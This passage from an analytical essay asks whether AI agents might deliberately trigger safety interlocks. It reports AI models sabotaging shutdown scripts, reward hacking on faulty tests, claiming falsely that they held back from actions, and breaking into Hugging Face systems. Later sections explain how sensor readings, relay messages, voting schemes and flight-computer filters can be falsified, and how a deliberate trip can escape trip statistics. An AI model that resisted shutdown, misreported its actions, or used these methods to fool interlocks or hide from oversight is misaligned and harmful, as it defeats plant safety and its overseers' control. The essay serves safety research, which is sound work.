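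From then on, Claude treated every return to the cave as a wrong turn. Justismills recounts in *the blackout strategy* that Claude decided the quickest way out was to let its whole team faint, and wrote a strategy file for doing so. At one point it wrote in its visible reasoning that "my best option now would be to deliberately lose a battle". It sacrificed the team at least eight times in a row.

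The plan could not work because the game sends a player back to the last Center they visited, and Claude had not visited one beyond the cave. Each blackout returned it to the side it had started from. It then bumped into walls looking for a nonexistent road to Cerulean City, wandered into the cave again and lost on purpose again. Claude's notes wrongly placed the Center beyond Mt. Moon, so both Claude and the critic took waking up there as success and the mistake went uncorrected.

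This is close to a deliberately induced trip. Claude brought about the condition that triggers the rule because it wanted to end up where it thought the rule would send it. Its intention is unusually clear because it left a written plan and repeated the action many times. However, it triggered a recovery rule in a children's game rather than a safety interlock, and it was wrong about what the rule did.

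Some viewers called the behaviour misaligned. justismills disagrees and blames the note-taking system, which led Claude to treat a wild guess as an established fact. That seems right about the motive, since Claude was trying to reach the next town, as its users wanted. But an agent with good motives and a false belief can still deliberately trip an interlock many times, and each trip is another chance for the interlock to fail.

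The case also suggests that an agent may keep inducing trips even when they bring it no benefit, since Claude misread each result as confirmation. Claude got through Mt. Moon after a little under three days, and later Claude models have finished the game.

### Leaving through a permitted exit

In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave language models a direct way to leave conversations and counted how often they used it. They tested three versions: a tool the model could call to end the conversation, a set phrase it could print to end it, and an inserted question asking whether it wanted to leave.

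To test models on realistic conversations, researchers used logs of people talking with older OpenAI models. Three open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, wrote new replies to every user message. They left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations at some point, depending on the model and the kind of exit.

Ensign and colleagues think these figures are too high. The logs contained another model's replies, which could raise the rate up to fourfold for reasons they couldn't fully explain. The inserted question also produced false exits, which inflated its count by about 22%. After adjusting for both, they estimate the models would leave between 0.06% and 7% of real conversations.

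They also wrote 1,630 test prompts representing situations in which some models leave. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open ones. About nine in ten of these prompts involve harmful requests, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

Many exits followed abuse or harmful requests, but some followed odder prompts, such as a user pretending to be the assistant or asking for a description of a six-month-old tuna sandwich. A Qwen model left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake. Its stated reason was that it no longer trusted itself to provide accurate information. If that was the real reason, the model was stopping to avoid further errors.

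Models also left without refusing the request in up to 13% of the real conversations, depending on the model and the exit. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, made two Qwen models refuse less but tended to make them leave more. With some jailbreaks, the models left without refusing in up to 34% of cases, compared with 0% to 2% normally.

Some of these combined figures are estimates, because a model that calls the exit tool often prints nothing else. Ensign and colleagues therefore measured refusals in separate runs without an exit and multiplied the two rates. Still, a developer who counts only refusals would miss some of the conversations that a model would leave if it could.

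None of this is manipulation, because the researchers offered the exit for the model to use as it saw fit, and using it isn't a claim that anything is dangerous. Taking a permitted exit is like staying away from an exam, which whoever emailed the bomb threats to Harvard could have done without deceiving anyone or closing four buildings.

The difference is less clear when an exit comes with conditions. Ensign and colleagues describe a tool for ending conversations that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Claude may use it only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user and an explicit warning. A model that goaded a user into abuse so that it could leave would be creating the condition for leaving, much as the tank's controller creates the pressure that sets off the trip. The models in the study didn't need to do this because they could leave at any time.

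The study is evidence that some models prefer to stop in some situations, which is one ingredient of an induced trip. The preference was not very stable, since the prompts that led a model to leave varied substantially with the kind of exit offered. A model that uses an exit it is given also might not be willing to raise a false alarm if it had no exit.

### Agents that carry on too long

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often don't stop even when they have a good reason to, which suggests that they aren't generally eager to stop. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces with working tools. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one and decline or ask a question about the other.

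In one task, the agent must check that the approved version of a draft law dates from 2024, then write a briefing on it. In the variant that the agent should decline, the file gives the date as 2024 but the official registry gives it as 2025. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly, so one that always acts or always declines scores zero.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. The models averaged 80.6% on tasks they should have done but only 59.1% on tasks they should have declined. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at declining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Newer models have since been released, but Liu and colleagues found no steady trend across generations. Newer Claude and Gemini models had become better at declining, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at acting and worse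 at declining.

In 74% of the failures where the problem emerged only during the work, the agents had already seen the evidence in a tool's output and went ahead anyway. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have declined, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account lacked the funds.

In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they took the action and then claimed they hadn't. Even this small share matters for any interlock that relies on what an agent writes, because the overseer would read that the agent had held back when the money had already gone.

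AgentAbstain does not measure how often agents stop needlessly. On tasks that an agent should have done, the success rate doesn't distinguish declining without good reason from making a mistake. Declining a task is also much less drastic than shutting down. But the results make it unlikely that these agents were looking for excuses to stop, since the benchmark included 263 cases where stopping was justified and the agents did not reliably stop.

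Some models hand decisions to humans too readily. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight models to predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a hotel guest kept a booking. Each question included a hint about how reliable a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. The model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

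If an escalation uses *c*ₗ of human labour and a wrong action does *c*_w of harm, measured in the same units, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*_w. When *c*_w is four times *c*ₗ, the threshold is 75%. An agent with 85% accuracy should then act, because the average loss is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 from acting and 1 from escalating.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju first gave the models no information about costs and estimated the accuracy at which each would escalate half the time. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, but 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the estimate was above 100%, so the fitted line predicted that they would escalate more than half the time even when the hint put accuracy at 100%.

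Whether a 91% threshold is too cautious depends on how much worse an error is than an escalation. It would suit a task in which an error is eleven times as bad, but not one in which it is four times as bad. A threshold above 100% is too high for any task in which escalating has any downside. But the models had nothing to gain by escalating, so a habit of caution explains the result better than a motive to avoid the work. Most of the models also overestimated their own accuracy (in 66% of the combinations of model and condition), which made them more likely to act.

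Training can change the threshold for escalating. After fine-tuning on worked examples of the cost calculation, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice almost every time, even on a type of decision left out of its training. Without the hint, however, the model made up accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84%. An escalation rule that relies on an agent's own estimate can therefore receive a false number even when the agent has no motive to cheat.

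In the mathematics experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, models could keep running by disabling the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs in the initial 2025 experiments. Some readers objected that the instructions were unclear, because the models were also told to finish the problems and couldn't do so once they were off. The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown even if the task was incomplete. Resistance fell, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs.

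One reader rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule. The model would earn points for solving problems until it was told of a shutdown, and after that only if the shutdown happened. Under this rule, o3 avoided shutdown in none of 100 runs and codex-mini in one. Adding a warning that the model would never run again made almost no difference. The reader had tuned the wording on codex-mini and another model but not on o3, so the o3 result is more convincing. The results suggest that the models were mainly pursuing whatever looked like the graded task, and that survival had little influence on their behavior.

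The scoring rule gets the models to comply by rewarding them for being shut down, at least once the notice has arrived. If that reward were larger than the reward for the remaining problems, a model would gain by making the notice arrive sooner. The reader checked only whether models avoided the shutdown, so nobody can tell from these runs whether they would have tried to cause it.

### Do agents raise false alarms?

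Agents also carried on too long in a serious incident in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. As Gomez (2026) recounts in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, some of the test's tasks were impossible as configured, and the agents looked for ways round the defects instead of reporting them. They continued for days after finding a correct answer because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's analysis lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four contributing patterns.

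In an experiment published in August 2026, Gomez tested whether a safe exit would help. Eight models worked on nine programming problems whose faulty automatic tests could reject a correct solution. An agent could cheat by hardcoding the expected answers or editing the test files, which is a form of reward hacking. Some agents had a reporting channel, a tool for telling an independent authority about a fault. Some had a written policy against cheating, and some had both. Each model made 45 attempts in every condition.

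| What the agents had | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither channel nor policy | 23.6% |
| A short instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| Reporting channel only | 15.0% |
| Written policy only | 9.7% |
| Reporting channel and written policy | 5.3% |

With both the channel and the policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating altogether. The other two were Gemini models, and one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often with the channel alone than with neither. The share of problems solved was about the same with both (52.5%) as with neither (50.6%). The tool's instructions told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so part of the channel's effect may have come from that advice.

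The agents filed 154 reports and named the actual fault in 153 of them. Only two reports came from attempts in which the agent also cheated. This is encouraging for anyone worried that agents will escalate to get out of work, but the experiment was not a hard test of their honesty, because every problem with a reporting channel had a fault. Gomez also ran nine problems that had no fault, but didn't offer the channel on those, so the experiment didn't measure how often agents would report a fault that didn't exist.

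The agents also had little to gain from a false report. They still had to solve the problem after filing one, and the tool's reply invited them to mention the fault in their solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used the channel most, worked longer on attempts where it filed a report. Gomez warns that agents might be less honest when they compete, since other researchers have seen misaligned agents file false reports to eliminate rivals.

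No AI system in these experiments, or in the incidents that Gomez describes, deliberately triggered a real safeguard on itself. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because an induced trip can look just like a spurious one, and a needless stop attracts less attention than a break-in. The experiments on language models also never combined the conditions that would make an induced trip most likely: a task on which the agent expects to do badly, a safeguard it can set off and no permitted way out.

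Training may soon give agents more reason to stop. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI proposed rewarding agents in training for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for solving a task and 6 for reporting that it is broken. If the agent has a 30% chance of solving a sound but difficult task, trying earns it 3 points on average. Calling the task broken earns it 6 if the grader accepts the report without checking. The grader would have to check each report against the task to avoid teaching agents to raise false alarms.

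## How can sensors be made to report a danger?

Industrial interlocks usually rely on instruments instead of the controller's reports, so a controller can't raise a false alarm just by claiming that something is wrong. But it may be able to influence the instruments. A reading passes through pipes, circuits, messages and rules on its way to the trip, and an agent that changes it at any stage can affect every later stage.

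### From the tank to the logic unit

The tank's reading starts as the real vapour pressure, which the controller can change with the heater and the vent valve.

Many pressure sensors sit at the end of a thin pipe called a sensing line and measure the pressure in that pipe. This normally matches the pressure in the vessel, but a closed valve or trapped gas can make the two differ. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Special Inspections* describes how gas in the sensing lines at the Perry nuclear plant probably caused a momentary reading of high pressure inside the reactor in February 2016. The gas had been there since a test ten months earlier, because the procedure workers followed afterwards left out the steps for venting and refilling the lines. An agent could cause a false reading on purpose if it operated the valves on a sensing line or wrote the maintenance procedures.

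A transducer inside the sensor converts the pressure into a weak electrical signal. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of physical attacks on sensors, explains that transducers also respond to things they aren't meant to measure. A microphone is meant to pick up sounds between 20 and 20,000 hertz, but it also responds to ultrasound and laser light, either of which can produce a recording of a voice when nobody has spoken. Some motion sensors give false readings when a sound makes their tiny moving parts resonate. *Sensor Security* (2022) attributes the problem to the physical signals around a sensor being unencrypted, which leaves the sensor unable to distinguish a genuine input from a fake one.

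To exploit this, the tank's controller would need a source of the right signal near the sensor, which most controllers don't have. A controller that runs heavy motors might be able to use their electrical noise if it reached the sensor's wiring, since wires can act as unintended antennas. Researchers have shown many of these attacks only in laboratories, and Xiao and colleagues cite doubts about how well they would work elsewhere.

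An amplifier then strengthens the signal, a filter removes noise and a converter turns the result into numbers. All three can introduce errors. Suppose the converter takes ten samples a second and interference makes the signal ripple ten times a second. Every sample then falls at the same point in the ripple. If that point is the crest, and the crest adds 4.2 bar, a tank at 6 bar shows a steady 10.2 bar and the interlock trips. The filter should remove the ripple before the signal reaches the converter, but real filters let some strong interference through.

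Finally, the sensor sends its reading to the logic unit. An agent that interferes at this stage does not have to deal with the physics of the sensor, but it needs access to the instrument's settings, the messages on the network or the logic unit itself, which the malware in the Saudi petrochemical plant targeted.

### False measurements on a power line

In May 2026, Mishchenko, Oleinikova and Erdődi reported in *Resilience of IEC 61850 Sampled Values-Based Protection Systems* how false messages affected a real protective relay. A protective relay is a safety device that monitors a power line and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a short circuit. In a digital substation, a separate device measures the current and voltage and sends the values to the relay over a network, typically without encryption.

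The test bed used two commercial Siemens devices. One took measurements and published them 4,000 times a second, and the other was the relay. An amplifier supplied physical currents and voltages calculated from a model of a small power grid. The relay's trip signal went back to the amplifier, so the researchers could see whether and when the relay tripped. For the first two tests, they placed a computer between the two devices, where it could change the measurements before they reached the relay.

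In the first test, the line was healthy. The current peaked at about 0.37 amperes, on the reduced scale that the relay uses, but the relay received values of about 22 amperes. The voltage it received fell to about 5 volts, from about 83 in normal operation. A real short circuit close to the relay also raises the current and lowers the voltage, and this type of relay detects short circuits from the ratio of voltage to current. That ratio fell from about 224 ohms to about 0.2. The relay tripped, disconnecting the healthy line, and raised no alarm about its data.

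In the second test, the researchers simulated a fault between one conductor and the ground while the relay received normal values. The relay didn't trip, and again there was no alarm.

The relay did detect a problem in two other tests. In one it received two conflicting streams of measurements, and in the other it lost its reliable time signal. Both times it raised alarms and blocked its own protection functions to avoid acting on bad data. When a real fault followed in the time-signal test, the relay didn't trip and the fault persisted.

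An interlock's default determines whether unreliable sensor data cause a trip. This relay stops protecting the line when its data become unreliable, whereas the tank's interlock trips when a wire breaks. An agent could therefore trip the tank's interlock by making a sensor fail, but it would need convincing false values to trip the relay.

The study covered only one relay model, and the attacker already had access to the network. It shows what somebody can do with that access, but not how easily an AI agent could get it. An agent that managed the substation's network might already have it.

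### How many channels have to be false

The relay depended on one stream of measurements, so falsifying that stream was enough to cause or prevent a trip. Many plants instead use voting among several channels, each made up of a sensor and the equipment that carries its reading. Under *k*-out-of-*n* voting, the interlock trips when at least *k* of the *n* channels report danger.

Suppose the tank is at a safe 6 bar. Every unaltered channel reports a safe pressure, so an agent that wants a trip must make *k* channels falsely report a high one.

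If the pressure really is above 10 bar, an agent that wants to prevent the trip can let at most *k* − 1 channels report the danger. It must make the other *n* − (*k* − 1) = *n* − *k* + 1 channels falsely show a safe pressure.

Adding the two numbers gives

*k* + (*n* − *k* + 1) = *n* + 1.

With a fixed number of channels, making a trip harder to fake makes a real danger easier to hide. If a designer raises *k*, the number of channels needed for a trip, by one, an agent must falsify one more channel to fake a trip and one fewer to hide a danger. Only adding channels can increase both numbers. For example, a designer who wants an agent to need three false channels in either case must install five and set the interlock to trip when three report danger.

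Engineers know the same relationship from their work on random faults. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that if a system trips when at least *k* of its *n* sensors report a danger, it avoids a needless trip only when at least *n* − *k* + 1 of them give no false alarm. Ye (2020) says in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that an industry guideline gives the wrong formula for 2-out-of-4 voting because it misses this conversion from *k* to *n* − *k* + 1.

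Ye's formulas also show how often random faults would cause a spurious trip. Suppose each channel falsely reports danger once in 50 years, so its rate *λ* is 0.02 a year. Repairs take *T* = 0.01 years, or just under four days. A fraction *β* = 5% of the false reports come from a cause that affects all the channels at once, such as a shared power supply. For 2-out-of-3 voting, the rate of spurious trips is

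6(1 − *β*)²*λ*²*T* + *βλ*.

The factor is 6 because any of the three channels can fail first, and either of the other two can fail before staff repair the first. The second term covers failures from shared causes.

| Voting | False channels that fire a trip | False channels that block a trip | Sum | Average time between random spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50 years |
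| 1-out-of-2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 25 years |
| 2-out-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | about 990 years |
| 2-out-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | about 980 years |
| 2-out-of-4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | about 960 years |

A designer who mainly worries about missing a danger might choose 1-out-of-2, because the interlock would miss one only if both channels failed. But random faults cause the most spurious trips in this arrangement, and an agent could trigger the interlock by falsifying just one channel.

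Shared causes account for nearly all the random spurious trips in the last three rows. Without them, a 2-out-of-3 arrangement would trip spuriously about once in 42,000 years instead of once in 980. An agent can also exploit a shared cause. If two sensors accept settings from the same account, an agent with access to it can falsify both almost as easily as one.

In a nuclear plant, a single valve can make several instruments give false readings. The US nuclear regulator, NRC (1993), reported that if an operator mistakenly closed one valve at the Susquehanna plant, every instrument on one sensing line would show high reactor pressure and low water level. The reactor would shut down and all its safety relief valves would open. In an incident that NRC describes elsewhere, an open valve did produce false high water levels on several instruments. The turbine tripped, which shut down the reactor.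 The false levels also reduced the redundancy of the logic that starts other safety functions.

An agent can sometimes cause a shutdown without making any channel report danger. Lundteigen and Rausand consider designs that shut a plant down automatically once *n* − *k* + 1 channels have detectably failed, because fewer than the *k* channels needed for a trip still work. In a 2-out-of-2 arrangement with this feature, an agent could cause a shutdown with one detectably failed sensor instead of two false readings.

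Voting among sensors also does not protect the later stages of an interlock. Ye gives the example of a pipeline with three pressure sensors, one logic unit and two shutdown valves in a row. The interlock trips when at least two of the three sensors report high pressure, but closing either valve stops the flow. An agent could therefore stop the flow by falsifying two sensor readings, influencing the logic unit or closing one valve.

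### When every sensor is right

These counts apply only when the agent falsifies readings. A controller that really overheats the tank doesn't need to falsify any channels under any voting rule, because every working sensor will report the high temperature.

Voting can even make this method more reliable. Suppose each sensor independently has a 10% chance of missing a real overpressure. Turning up the heater then causes a trip 90% of the time with one sensor and 97.2% of the time with 2-out-of-3 voting. The plant's owner added the extra sensors to make a real danger less likely to go unnoticed, but they also raise *h*, the agent's chance of causing a trip when it tries.

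Much research on sensor attacks defines them in a way that excludes changing the quantity a sensor is meant to measure. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), for example, excludes playing audible sound to a microphone or shining visible light at a camera. By the same standard, overheating the tank is not an attack on its pressure sensors.

Safety engineers expect control systems to create real dangers sometimes. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a storage tank whose control system opens the filling valve by mistake, so a separate safety system has to prevent an overflow. The calculation assumes that such demands on the safety system are rare, which wouldn't hold for a controller that was trying to get itself stopped.

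An agent may also be able to create the condition a sensor measures without creating the danger. Lundteigen and Rausand mention fire detectors that respond to the flame of a welding torch. The detectors correctly detect a flame, but the building isn't on fire. Similarly, the Susquehanna instruments would have correctly measured the pressure in their sensing line, which was no longer the pressure in the reactor. If the tank's controller could pressurise only the short pipe that leads to the sensors, all three would read 10.2 bar while the vessel stayed at 6. This would trip the interlock without the risk of a burst tank.

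In some plants, control and protection systems also share instruments. NRC's *Issue 50* describes reactors that use the same water-level instruments to control the water supply and to trigger an automatic shutdown. A 1982 review concluded that the two systems could interfere with each other in some configurations. A shared instrument gives an agent in charge of the control system one more way to affect the interlock.

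### Qantas Flight 72

Plants and vehicles also filter their readings so that a brief error doesn't trigger a response. On 7 October 2008, a rare pattern of false data passed through such a filter on an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth and sent the plane into a sudden dive. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its final report three years later.

The false data concerned the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The A330's flight computers therefore have a safety interlock that pushes the nose down when they detect a dangerously high angle.

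The aircraft had three units supplying this angle. The computers used the average of units 1 and 2 and compared all three as a check. Taking the middle value would have been simplest, but the sensors for units 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage. In a sideways slip both could be wrong in the same way, and the middle value would then be wrong even if the sensor on the left was correct.

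ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains how the check worked:

- If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers ignored the new readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If the difference lasted longer than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
- After 1.2 seconds, they accepted the current average for one sample, without comparing the three units again or limiting how far the value could jump.

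A single brief spike was therefore harmless, as was a unit whose readings stayed wrong. The problem arose when a spike lasting less than one second was followed by another that was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended.

While the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, unit 1 began sending spikes in all its measurements, probably because it was labeling one measurement's value as another. The filter worked for two minutes, then failed when two spikes arrived with the wrong spacing. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees and the second spike was 50.6, so the computers calculated an average of about 26 and registered that the aircraft was close to a stall.

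Two protective functions moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by a combined 10 degrees. The captain pulled back at once, but this had no effect for nearly two seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet before returning to its altitude, and the drop threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

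The size of the error mattered as well as its timing, and a more extreme false reading would have done less harm. If the average had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have switched to a simpler mode without one of the two protections, and the dive would have been weaker.

The filter's weakness came from an attempt to fix a voting problem. During a test flight in December 1991, units 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected unit 1, which was right. Airbus redesigned the method and added the 1.2-second rule. Its engineers considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the new design could handle any failure of one unit. They identified only one way a false dive could happen, which required two units to be wrong at the same time, and they estimated its probability at less than one in a billion per flight hour.

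### Faults that somebody chooses

The ATSB found that the flaw was within the limits of the certification rules, which allowed a hazard of this severity up to once in ten million flight hours. The accident was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours, but Airbus still redesigned the method.

This reasoning works for accidental faults. The accident was rare because a unit had to start producing spikes, which had happened only three known times in over 128 million hours of operation, and then two spikes had to arrive with the right spacing. Someone who could write false values into the data would not need either to happen by chance.

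Suppose the tank's interlock takes a reading every second and trips only after three high readings in a row. If random noise makes one reading in a thousand falsely high, and the errors are independent, the probability of three in a row is one in a billion. Noise would then cause a spurious trip about once every 32 years, but an agent that can change the readings could cause one in three seconds.

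Voting has the same weakness. If two sensors each have a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong in a given hour, and their faults are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in ten billion. But suppose an agent has a method that falsifies a sensor 90% of the time. Even if its two attempts are independent, it falsifies both sensors 81% of the time. If the method always works on either both sensors or neither, it falsifies both 90% of the time. The one in ten billion figure covers only faults that occur without tampering, so the owner can't use it to estimate how likely an agent is to falsify both sensors.

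Xiao and colleagues similarly find that combining several sensors, using feedback control and interpreting the data with AI can each help against sensor attacks in general, but none is a complete defence. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) showed that text can also cause the safeguards around language models to reject harmless requests.

Choosing a fault still requires access and knowledge. Airbus's own engineers missed the 1.2-second pattern during the redesign, and it was discovered only after the accident. An outsider who could send false data but didn't know the rule might have sent many spikes without changing the flight path. The same unit had produced spikes in 2006, with false stall warnings over half an hour, and nobody reported any change in the aircraft's path.

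An agent that learns by trial and error may not need to know the filter's rule to fool it. Suppose the tank's controller trains in a simulator that includes the interlock's filter, and it loses points for every minute out of range. If a pattern that fools the filter appears by chance once in a million runs, ten million runs will contain about ten examples. Each one ends the losses early, so training may make the pattern more common, as it taught simulated robots to fall over. The controller could then start work at the real plant with a habit of producing a fault that the designers expected once in several decades.

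How easily anyone would notice depends partly on where the agent learned the pattern. On Flight 72, the spikes set off a stream of cockpit warnings before the aircraft dived, while the filter was still keeping the spikes from affecting the controls. An agent that experimented on a working plant would probably leave similar signs of its failed attempts, but one that had practised in a simulator might succeed the first time.

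## What do industrial trip records and bypass audits show?

If an agent fooled its interlock at the first attempt, the plant would record one more trip, and somebody would have to work out the cause, probably starting by comparing it with earlier trips. Regulators and grid operators have counted trips for years, but they were mainly looking for faulty equipment and staff mistakes, so a deliberate trip would be hard to pick out of their figures.

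### What the trip records count

A scram is the sudden shutdown of a nuclear reactor, usually by rapidly inserting control rods to stop the chain reaction. An automatic system or an operator can start one. NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* covers scrams at US commercial reactors since 2011. NRC staff compile it from the event reports that plants have to file, considering whether the reactor was running, whether the shutdown was planned and whether it was a response to a degraded plant condition. Some reports don't settle these questions, so the count depends partly on judgement.

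*Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally by the trade website NukeWorker rather than the regulator, lists 774 US reactor scrams between 2011 and early 2026, of which automatic systems started 460 and operators started 314. It gives a peak of 69 in 2013 and an average of 41 a year over the last five full years. The country has a little over 90 reactors, so each one scrams about once every two years. Reactors have taken about 11 days on average to return to full power. An agent seeking a long stop would therefore get one from a scram, whereas the tank's controller gained almost nothing when the supervisor restarted the tank within minutes.

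These figures include justified scrams, so they are best treated as an upper limit on needless ones. Users of NRC's dashboard can filter scrams by year, plant, site and month, but not by cause. To find out whether somebody caused a scram on purpose, they would have to read the event reports and rely on what the plant knew when it filed them. Operators started about two in five scrams, and if an agent had persuaded an operator to start one, NRC would count it as an ordinary manual scram.

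Electricity grid records come closer to counting needless trips. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, uses the term misoperation when a protection system doesn't perform as it should. The term covers failures to trip, slow trips and unnecessary trips, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unnecessary trips are by far the largest category. These categories describe what the equipment did, not whether anyone intended it. The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations as a percentage of all protection system operations, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025).

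WECC, which oversees reliability on the western grid, reported 53 misoperations (mistaken protective actions) and 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports a rate of nearly 6% for the middle of the continent in 2024, that region's lowest in six years.

An agent that deliberately caused real faults would make this rate look better. If one had done so 100 times on the western grid in that quarter, each trip would have been correct, so WECC would have counted 53 misoperations among 1,323 operations, and the rate would have fallen to 4.0%. If the agent had instead fed the relays false measurements, as Mishchenko and colleagues did in their test, the 100 trips would probably have counted as misoperations. The rate would then have risen to 11.6%, and someone would surely have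 investigated.

The definitions that engineers use for plants like the tank have the same blind spot. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, distinguish three events, all of which happen without a "demand", meaning the dangerous condition that the safety system exists to handle:

- a spurious operation, when one element of the system activates, such as a sensor or a valve;
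- a spurious trip, when the elements that activate are enough to carry out the safety function;
- a spurious shutdown, when the process stops, wholly or in part.

If a pressure sensor on the tank sticks at 10.2 bar, the fault counts as a spurious operation. It is also a spurious trip if the tank has only that sensor, because the tank then shuts down. With 2-out-of-3 voting, the tank keeps running until a second sensor goes wrong.

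A controller that overheats the tank causes none of these, because the demand is real. A controller that falsifies the reading does cause a spurious trip, but an engineer would have trouble recording it as deliberate. Lundteigen and Rausand's diagram of causes includes hardware failures, lost utilities, the environment, poor maintenance and human error, but no deliberate trips. They also cite an industry document that defines a spurious trip as "a non-intended process shutdown", whereas an induced trip is intended, at least by the agent.

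An agent that wanted to keep its deliberate trips out of the statistics on faulty interlocks would do best to create a real danger, because the trip would then be recorded as the interlock working correctly.

### Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, the Doel 4 nuclear reactor in northern Belgium shut down automatically after its steam turbine, in the non-nuclear part of the plant, lost its lubricating oil. World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) reported within a week that the oil had escaped through an undamaged valve. FANC, the Belgian nuclear regulator, thought the probable cause was "voluntary manual intervention" and said neither workers nor the public had been in danger.

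The turbine lost 65,000 litres of oil in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. It drained so fast because the valve was a safety feature. *The seven-year-long investigation into an attempted sabotage of the Doel* (2021), a news report reposted on a blog, describes it as part of a system for emptying the oil quickly into an emergency reservoir if there was a fire. Nobody had given an order to open it. Ten years later, the Belgian broadcaster BRF reported that the culprit had turned round the sign on the valve so that it still read "closed".

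The plant could not stop the turbine in time, and its shaft seized. World Nuclear News' *'Significant damage' to Doel 4 turbine* (2014) describes the damage that the owner, Electrabel, found when it opened the turbine. VRT NWS gave an early repair estimate of €30 million, while BRF later put repairs and lost production together at almost €140 million. The automatic shutdown protected the reactor but came too late to save the turbine. The tank could also be damaged if its controller used real overpressure to trigger a stop, even if the interlock worked perfectly.

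That December, FANC's director general told a parliamentary subcommittee that this was sabotage and that investigators had ruled nothing out (Dierick, 2015, *État des lieux de la sécurité des centrales nucléaires belges*). They considered terrorism and an employee with a grudge. More than five years after the event, police published a composite portrait of a suspect. Prosecutors said then that whoever pulled the lever "must be an employee or a subcontractor" of Engie, the parent company (Galindo, *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*). But too many people had access to that part of the plant. BRF explains that the plant had not yet matched access cards closely to each employee's job, and that the area had too few cameras. The authorities closed the file in 2022 without identifying anyone, and nobody has claimed responsibility.

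Whoever did it caused the trip, but may not have wanted it. The turned sign would have delayed anyone looking for the leak, but that would help someone who wanted to wreck the turbine, stop the plant or just avoid being caught, so it doesn't settle the motive. Damage seems the more likely aim, since draining the turbine is a very destructive way to get a shutdown. But a worker who only wanted the plant off might not have expected the shaft to seize, or might not have cared. BRF also reports a claim by the energy expert Alex Polfliet that somebody had twice tried to sabotage pumps at the plant in the preceding weeks. If that is right, it suggests persistence, but the aim is still unclear.

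An investigator could hardly hope to learn more in such a case. The cause of the trip was obvious within days, the act was plainly deliberate, and the police had years to work on it, but they couldn't establish a motive because they never found the person. If an AI controller had opened the valve, the owner would know which controller did it but would still have to find out why.

FANC responded mainly by tightening access controls at every Belgian nuclear plant. It ordered more cameras, a revised badge system and a "four eyes" rule under which employees may enter certain areas only in pairs, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*.

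### Triton

The malware in Perez's account of a Saudi petrochemical plant shut the plant down twice, and nobody found it after the first trip.

The plant was Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea. Its safety controllers were Triconex units made by the French company Schneider Electric. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reconstructs the intrusion from public reports. The attackers got into the company's office network through a badly configured firewall by May 2017. They used stolen administrator credentials to reach a workstation where engineers programmed the safety controllers. On 2 June their malware, later called Triton, accidentally shut down one controller, and the refinery stopped.

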